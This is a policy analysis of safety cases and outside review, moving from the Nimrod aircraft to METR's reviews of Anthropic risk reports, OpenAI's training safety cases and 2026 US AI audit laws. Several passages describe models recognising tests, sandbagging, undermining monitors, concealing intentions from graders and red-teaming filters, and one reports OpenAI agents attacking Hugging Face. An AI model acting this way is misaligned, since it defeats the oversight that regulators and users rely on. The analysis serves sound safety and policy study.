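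Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the more basic objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she wrote that reviewers have the same bias. She also thought it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to judge a new argument for every system, and preferred detailed rules based on past accidents, which an inspector can apply without judging such arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

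Leveson wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and governments often introduced safety cases in response to serious accidents.

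In *Safety Cases* (2021), safety engineers at the University of York who defend the practice accept Leveson's point that confirmation bias is a real problem, but reject some of the other objections as based on false premises. To get better evidence, they want researchers to establish what people need from safety assurance, then trace how writing a safety case meets or fails to meet those needs, and finally measure the results and the cost. Another engineer in the mailing-list discussion argued that every way of assuring safety needs strong review. He understood Leveson to mean that detailed rules reduce the effort of review.

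Both critics and defenders of safety cases can cite the Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer. It is also a good example of writers assuming the conclusion they were supposed to test. But the design flaws date from between 1969 and 1989, long before the MOD required safety cases for military aircraft in 2002, so the earlier arrangements had missed them too. The list of hazards did include a fire at the duct, and the reports that QinetiQ signed off marked much of that list as unfinished rather than hiding the gaps behind a persuasive argument. Confirmation bias may explain why nobody thought it necessary to read the reports, but a reader wouldn't have needed great expertise to see that BAE hadn't finished.

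I think the Nimrod is stronger evidence against accepting a safety case without reading it than against writing one. We can't tell from one aircraft whether detailed rules would have worked better.

### The Military Aviation Authority

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how the MOD managed airworthiness and dealt with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Haddon-Cave had wanted an authority independent of the teams that ran the aircraft, so that a project team would no longer have the final say on its own work. In a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and praised the new authority's progress. He was judging the results of his own advice, so an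 outside assessment would be more convincing.

The authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls. Under the manual, the team must list the managed hazards and prove that it followed the regulations. It must also explain how it will use the aircraft, how much confidence the evidence deserves and how it manages safety from day to day. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has added an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings to the guide its inspectors use to assess safety cases.

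## What an outside reviewer can sign about an AI safety case today

The few outsiders who have reviewed AI developers' safety arguments have read them closely and published their objections, unlike QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them. But there is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model has to be, so these reviewers find it easier to catch factual errors, such as a miscounted survey answer, than to say whether a risk is acceptable.

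### Three arguments that a model is safe enough

A developer can argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't use its dangerous abilities even if it had the chance. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases for 2024 models to use the first argument, and those for much more dangerous models to need one of the other two.

The evidence for inability comes mostly from tests. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and draw a red line for each. The developer then shows that the model falls short of each line. But a model can fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, so they must try hard to make it succeed. They also need a margin for later improvements. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the margin covers a year of expected progress in prompts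 and supporting software, and the developer must write a new safety case once progress has used up the margin.

This argument gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic found that most of its tests of independent work had become too easy for its model Claude Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch what a model does, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer systems. The usual evidence that they work is that skilled testers tried to get past them and failed. If testers make 300 independent attempts to trick a filter and none works, they can be 95 per cent confident that attempts like theirs succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But if users make 100,000 such attempts in a year, a success rate just under 1 per cent would let almost 1,000 through. A reviewer could sign for the 300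 attempts and the arithmetic, but no standard sets an acceptable number of successes, and real attackers may be more inventive than the testers.

The third argument depends on how the model would choose to behave. Developers put it in invented situations where misbehaving would be easy or rewarding, and they look for signs of hidden goals in its internal workings. Unlike an oil tank, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. *Safety Cases*, a set of sketches from Anthropic in 2024, describes a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it deliberately does badly on tests or undermines the systems that monitor it. A reviewer could truthfully attest that such a model had behaved well in every test and still know little about what it would do elsewhere.

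| Argument | What an outsider could attest now | What needs a judgement of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | The developer tested the right version, reported the scores correctly and tried specified ways to improve them | Failing these tests means the model couldn't help cause a catastrophe |
| Safeguards hold | The safeguards were running, and a stated number of attacks failed | The remaining failures are rare and harmless enough |
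| The model won't use the ability | The model behaved as reported in the scenarios tested | Its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in real use |

A numerical limit on acceptable risk would help with the right-hand column only if someone could measure a model against it. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance per year that a system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to show by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below that limit. Aircraft engineers can claim very low failure rates because they understand how the parts work and can calculate how those parts fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers seldom have this understanding of behaviour that a model has learned from data.

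### What the specialists dispute

One dispute is whether anyone can write a safety case for a model alone. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The hazards are in the software's surroundings, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the places people will use it.

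*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) similarly makes the argument about the general-purpose model one part of a larger case, which also covers any model trained for the specific task, the whole system around it and the ethical trade-offs. In one of its examples, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Nobody could assess that hazard without knowing about the patients and the ward. The parts of the larger case need such different expertise that one signatory could hardly answer for all of them.

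Buhl and colleagues allowed for a much broader setting, such as an assistant that anyone with a free account can use for almost anything. This is reasonable for some catastrophic risks. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter where the user is. A broad setting works less well for the other two arguments, because safeguards and behaviour depend on what the model has access to.

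In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers typically write a safety case after training and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument. They also found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. An adequacy review would most need to examine that missing explanation.

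Habli co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent criticisms. The comparison with aircraft also assumes that developers know which training decisions make a model safe. Buhl and colleagues, who mostly favour safety cases, admitted in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby reached a similar conclusion and suggested relying less on the model. An engineer can add a guard, which is a separate, simpler component that checks the model's actions as it runs. An outsider who doesn't understand the model might still be able to attest that the guard works, provided someone can write down which actions it should stop.

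Some AI safety researchers doubt the whole idea of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Leveson made much the same complaint about engineers who set out to prove a system safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the start of development.

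### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI adopted part of this idea in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

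Much of the guidance described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* covers things an outsider could check. Under this guidance, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents do. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to conceal its intentions. An auditor with access could confirm that a developer had done both. Other recommendations, such as repeatedly attacking the sandbox to find and close its gaps, require a judgment about how much is enough. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them all and still have no argument that the finished model was safe to release.

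The signatories would be the developer's own executives. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to read it, but their employer loses time if they say no.

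By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore reviews adequacy internally, as the Ministry of Defence did when it accepted its own safety case for the Nimrod.

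### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By May 2026 it had reviewed all or part of three Anthropic risk reports. These reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases, because each presents evidence that the risk from particular models is very low.

The first, in 2025, was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk from two of its models "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic explained this phrase as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, but neither phrase defines an amount of risk. METR agreed with the conclusion.

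For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR compared the five redacted passages with the public version and found that they hadn't greatly influenced its conclusions. This is useful for an outsider to sign because a reader of the public report couldn't have checked it.

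The reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests. METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain", partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial and partly because outside testing had found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it is serious for anyone asked to attest to adequacy, because without such a limit no test result could clearly count as a failure.

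METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) assesses another Anthropic report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought it could. The review examines this survey in detail and shows how a reviewer can treat facts, method and adequacy differently.

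Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and said that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that this made the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

A bigger fault in the method was that the most reassuring answer on the form, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1 per cent. The survey's title and wording also signalled that its purpose was to rule the ability out. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

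METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Months of public use are fairly good evidence of whether a model can automate research, since many users would have tried to automate their own and some would have announced success. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, which a model might delay or hide. Dam I had stood for more than forty years when the engineers certified it, and it collapsed soon afterward. Evidence from public use also doesn't exist before release, when a signature would be most useful.

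### The terms of the reviews

METR has said that it doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, and its account of the May review mentions no fee. If it wasn't paid, it had less to lose from a critical finding than the auditors in Gujarat or TÜV SÜD in Brazil. But it needed Anthropic's cooperation. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants to end the veto.

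METR (2026) also published two versions of the May review, one of the report as received and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended the first. Publishing both lets readers see what the reviewer caught, which they can't do when a client quietly fixes an error before anyone signs.

No similar review of another developer's own safety case is publicly known. The closest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR did its own assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, rather than reviewing a developer's written argument. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR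 disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. These terms were better than the veto, although all four companies had to agree to take part.

The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't done so.

Even an investigation after an accident can depend on the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, and METR investigated how the agents had behaved. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also needed OpenAI's records, which it analysed with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. Even without a fee, a reviewer who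 can't afford to work without free credits has some reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides them. A model from the same family may also overlook the same things as the model in the attack.

### What the assurance levels measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels to state how far readers can trust their findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft.

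Level 1 is the best current practice, and METR's reviews are probably around that level. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general. For the leading companies, they want Level 2 soon, with more access to confidential information. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company.

These levels would have been useful to a reader of the Nimrod safety case, because QinetiQ's signature would have deserved a very low one. But they measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model. An auditor at Level 4 could establish beyond doubt that a developer had honestly reported a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and someone would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

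Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Most of that is compliance auditing, which an outsider can do now. Audits against the standards that developers already cite are also limited to compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has the management system it describes without deciding whether any of its models is safe enough.

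The paper does address several weaknesses that allowed bad signatures in other industries. It recommends disclosing financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and finding ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company. A non-profit body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audits would also state their assumptions and lapse when those stopped being true, possibly within days. A British fire form was valid for five years, and an AI developer can change its model many times in that period.

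More than forty people contributed to the paper, some of them from METR and other organisations that might do the auditing. The contributors from these organisations have a stake in more audits being done, but they also know better than most how little access reviewers get now.

### Who would hold the licence?

No state licenses people to judge whether an AI model is safe enough, and it isn't obvious which profession should do it. In its May review, METR said it hadn't deeply investigated one of Anthropic's assumptions because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A single reviewer would have the same gaps in expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia, and recent American bills would license organisations instead of individuals.

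Governments have tried to license people for similar work before. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and professionals, opposed licensing because it considered the field's body of knowledge too unsettled to test applicants on. It also feared that a licence would give the public false confidence, since nobody could show that licensed engineers would write safer software. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, helped lead the ACM's study of licensing for people who work on safety-critical software.

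David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed engineer in Canada, argued for licensing software engineers. Companies were hiring people to write software that could kill someone, and many had never learned basic methods for designing and checking it. A licence could at least keep those people from signing. He thought a profession could require its members to know what was already established even while its knowledge was incomplete, as older branches of engineering had done.

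Texas at first had no exam in software engineering and licensed experienced engineers on their record and references. The organisation that writes American engineering exams introduced one in 2013. After five sittings, only 81 people had taken it, and the organisation dropped it after April 2019.

The lack of settled knowledge can't fully explain this, because the examiners agreed on what to test. A more likely reason is that few software engineers needed the licence. Most states let engineers work on their employer's products without one, and hardly any law required a licensed engineer to sign off software. Licensed site professionals in Massachusetts, by contrast, have steady work because polluters need their signatures. A licence for AI reviewers would probably attract few people unless developers needed their signatures. If they did, the ACM's objection would matter more, because the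 public would be relying on those signatures.

### Does the standard have to come first?

The argument for waiting is that a signature on adequacy means little if nobody can show it was wrong. The engineers who certified Dam I at least had a calculated safety factor and a customary minimum to compare it with. An AI reviewer who signed that a risk was "very low" could defend that judgment after almost any outcome short of a catastrophe. A disciplinary panel or an insurer could not easily tell a careful review from a careless one.

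In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI also calls for standards, which it says could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and a baseline for how rigorous safeguards must be. Its leaders later proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

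Reviewers willing to sign now can argue that their reviews would help create a standard. For example, if Anthropic responds to METR's criticism of its survey by adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, the next reviewer can expect one. After a few more reviews, a developer that offers nothing below 50 per cent will look careless. Courts already judge professionals partly by what their competent colleagues do, and published reviews could give them a basis for comparison. British assessors had been signing external wall forms for two years before PAS 9980 set out how to assess a wall.

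Waiting for a fixed rule may also be a mistake. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn AI safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is meant to fit its argument to the system and be revised continually. A rule based on the tests of early 2026 would soon have been out of date, since most of Anthropic's tests were already no longer adequate for Claude Opus 4.6.

However, signing reviews doesn't by itself create a standard for them. After nine years of streamside certificates in British Columbia, the professional associations still had no guidelines for the work, and British fire assessors couldn't learn much from each other because their detailed reports usually stayed with the client. For a standard to develop, reviewers of AI models would have to publish their reasons, including their disagreements with the developer, and somebody would have to compare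 the reviews and write down what the good ones had in common. With so few reviewers, there is also a risk that METR's practices would become the standard by default.

This evidence makes a strong case for letting reviewers sign statements about facts and method now. METR needed no agreed level of acceptable risk to find a wrong count and a badly designed question, and another reviewer could check both findings. Opinions on adequacy are also worth publishing, provided the reviewer gives reasons and states when the opinion lapses. The case for waiting is stronger where a signature would replace an official's decision to let a developer release a model, because the public would then depend on a test that nobody has defined.

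Methods for estimating a risk can improve as reviewers sign more reports, but that experience can't establish how much risk is tolerable. Massachusetts published a limit for cancer risk, and its site professionals determine whether a particular building exceeds it. OpenAI's leaders say society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. If that is right, a public body would have to set the limit for AI too, and a licensed reviewer could then attest to whether a model is within it.

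## Who signs and who is liable under the American AI audit laws and bills of 2026

No American law sets a tolerable level of risk for an AI model, but in 2026 legislators began to decide who may check developers' safety work and what liability the checkers face if they get it wrong. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has created an official designation for AI auditors. The FRONTIER bill, introduced in the House of Representatives, would have government-licensed firms judge whether the biggest developers' safety measures are good enough. It would also protect those firms from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

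The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), California's SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced. SB 813 and the *FRONTIER Act* call a designated or licensed body an independent verification organization (IVO).

| | Illinois SB 315 (law) | California SB 813 (law) | FRONTIER bill, adequacy assessment |
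|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a check | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who signs | The lead auditor | The law doesn't require a signature | The IVO's lead partner or equivalent |
| What the signatory certifies | The results of a compliance audit | Nothing specified | The report is accurate, and the IVO was qualified, independent and followed the rules. A separate opinion covers corrective actions |
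| Who reads it | The public and state officials, with redactions | The client. The state gets a yearly report on the IVO's methods | The Commerce Department in full, and the public with redactions |
| What the signatory risks | Ordinary lawsuits | Ordinary lawsuits and loss of the designation | Loss of the IVO's licence. After a catastrophe, lawsuits only for wilful misconduct |

The Illinois law and the House bill both deal with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

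### Illinois and the compliance audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. California and New York already required safety reporting from large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to add an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

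From January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the developer looks for catastrophic risks, which abilities it treats as dangerous and what it does about them. An auditor must check every year that the developer has followed the framework.

Section 10(d) of the Illinois statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section" and does not require the auditor to assess whether the safeguards are sufficient. The word "adequacy" appears in section 10 only in the list of things the framework must cover, where the developer has to explain how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also calls it a compliance audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes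 it as testing compliance with the framework requirements.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to run 200 tests in which experts try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and to release the model only if no more than 5 per cent of the attempts succeed. Eight succeed, which is 4 per cent, so the developer releases the model and the auditor can truthfully sign. If the developer had recently raised its limit from 1 to 5 per cent, it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. The auditor could check that it did, but nobody in the scheme has to decide whether 5 per cent is tolerable.

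Section 10 may take the auditor further than this, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an audit of compliance with the section has to cover them. If a developer announces that the risk from its model is very low, the auditor needs some view of the risk to know whether that is misleading. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor only has to decide whether a sensible developer could have believed the claim. That still requires weighing the evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

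The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and must normally explain them. The agency must review reports of safety incidents, but section 10 doesn't require it to review audit reports.

An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence" but does not need a licence that could be revoked. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted along with two later amendments, provided for fines on developers but not on auditors. According to Latham & Watkins, the fines in the final law are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. Members of the public can't sue just because someone broke the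 Act.

Ordinary contract and negligence law would still apply to the auditor. The developer could sue over careless work. An investor who relied on the published report would have a harder time, because anyone can read the report online and Cardozo refused to protect such an "indeterminate class." Someone injured by the model would have to show that a better compliance audit would have prevented the injury, which it would not have done if the developer had perfectly followed a bad framework.

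The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

### California's optional designation

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for an auditor to qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending or removing one. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. The groups could produce some of the written guidance that AI reviewers now lack.

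No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO reports to the state each year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but doesn't have to hand over its findings about any AI system. What it certifies would depend on its contract with the client or on some other law.

When the agency writes its removal procedures, it must consider factors such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The list doesn't include cases where a system turns out to be dangerous after an IVO has approved it. An auditor that lost the designation could keep auditing, whereas a licensed site professional in Massachusetts who loses the licence can't sign clean-up opinions.

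Another California bill, AB 1405, deals with auditors who don't seek the designation. Its 2025 version would have required them to enrol with the same agency before auditing an AI system under a state law, and would have let the public report misconduct. Such a register can show who signed an audit, which was hard to establish for British fire forms, but enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor is any good.

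Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to one of those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it was careful. The family could reply that the auditor never tested for this kind of attack, or that the report warned of the weakness and the developer ignored it. Courts already treat common industry practice in much the same way, as they did in the case of the tugs without radios. The provision may therefore change little at trial, but it protects developers much less than an earlier proposal would have.

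### Ball's proposal to protect certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteered. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Early versions of SB 813 would also have given certified developers some protection in injury cases.

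The trade gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny that no law requires. It also spares them from having a jury decide, after an accident, which of many possible misuses they should have foreseen. Private bodies might also update their standards faster than a legislature could.

Opponents of this kind of shield object that it takes a claim away from victims who had no say in the certificate. It would also make refusing a certificate riskier for the certifier. An audit in Illinois gives the developer a report, whereas a certificate under Ball's scheme would protect it against claims that could run to billions of dollars. Because that protection would be worth far more than the certifier's fee, a developer refused a certificate would have a strong reason to look for another certifier. TÜV SÜD's staff worried about refusing Vale even though they stood to lose only contracts.

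Government oversight of the certifiers could limit this, but without a standard of adequacy, officials would struggle to recognise a certificate that was too generous. California's compromise avoids some of the danger, because a court can give a weak audit little weight.

### What an IVO would sign under the FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER bill on 23 July 2026. The bill would require an annual compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the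 developer uses only internally.

An official at the IVO would sign each report to certify four things:

1. The report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.
2. The IVO was qualified to do the assessment.
3. The IVO had no conflict of interest.
4. The assessment followed the regulations.

An IVO could truthfully sign all four of these statements even if it found the developer's safeguards inadequate, so a developer that advertised a "certified assessment" might be telling the public very little.

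The body of the report contains the adequacy judgement, and the report must also list any weaknesses and recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them. Within another seven days, the IVO must provide a second signed document giving its professional opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The developer passes this opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the report.

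This second signature does cover adequacy, but the IVO can base it on the developer's promises. For example, the IVO might sign in January that a developer's plan to install a new monitoring system by March is good enough. If the developer then dropped the plan and the IVO determined that its earlier findings no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report, and its opinion could lapse within that time.

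The bill doesn't require a favourable opinion before a developer releases a model. It doesn't directly require the developer to make the recommended corrections either, although the regulations could. If the IVO concludes that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model by emergency order.

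### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER bill defines "acceptable" mitigation, which neither state law does. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $100 billion of benefits in a year. It puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe that year at 1 in 1,000, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO looks at the same test results and puts the chance at 1 in 50. The expected loss is then $200 billion, and the model fails. Both IVOs have applied the definition correctly, and there is no reliable way to settle which probability is right.

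The definition also requires the IVO to estimate benefits, which is work for economists more than safety engineers. A verifier would have to decide how to weigh a medical discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, and whether profits count as a benefit. The people who benefit may not be those exposed to the risk.

The FRONTIER test is fairly lenient even if the numbers are exactly right. By the first IVO's estimate, a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $5 billion on average, but the developer wouldn't have to add it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The "as low as reasonably practicable" test that applied to the Nimrod would require it. The FRONTIER test would also allow a model with ten times the benefits to pose ten times the risk.

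The department's regulations would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, so officials could narrow these disagreements, for instance by specifying how to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. But the bill itself would leave the hardest part of the standard to the people applying it.

### What the government would check

Under the FRONTIER bill, federal officials would review the IVO's method instead of each model. A licence applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, measures and staff, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise.

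An official would find it hard to make that finding, because specialists in the field still disagree about what the evidence shows, as the last section described. A cautious Under Secretary might not license any IVO. The adequacy assessments would then never begin, because the developers' duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the department first licenses one with room for clients.

The IVO would send every assessment report in full directly to the department at the same time as to the developer, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one. The bill doesn't require officials to judge whether the report is right, but they could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" its findings. The wording seems to let them assign it to a different IVO. This would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that officials could choose never to order one.

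### Should anyone be able to sue the IVO?

The FRONTIER bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Someone whose business was destroyed could not sue the IVO, even for wilful misconduct.

The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. Claimants would have to prove all three by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require.

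A reviewer who signed a report without reading it, as QinetiQ did, would probably be immune, because laziness isn't a wrongful purpose. A reviewer who signed to keep a client might not be, but the claimants would need evidence of the motive, and they couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge had considered its request to dismiss the case. In the Brumadinho litigation, emails are the best evidence of what the engineers were thinking. Claimants under this bill would have to defeat the request to dismiss without comparable evidence.

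The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so an IVO could apparently face an ordinary negligence claim if a model killed ten people but not if it killed a thousand. It also covers only licensed IVOs, so an unlicensed firm that did the simpler compliance audit would have no protection.

Supporters of immunity can point to British fire assessors, who turned down work that insurers wouldn't cover. Under this bill, an AI catastrophe means at least 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A firm's $50 million insurance policy would cover at most a twentieth of the smallest qualifying property loss, and one successful claim would put the firm out of business. Because the standard of adequacy is vague, even careful firms would have reason to fear such a claim and decline the work.

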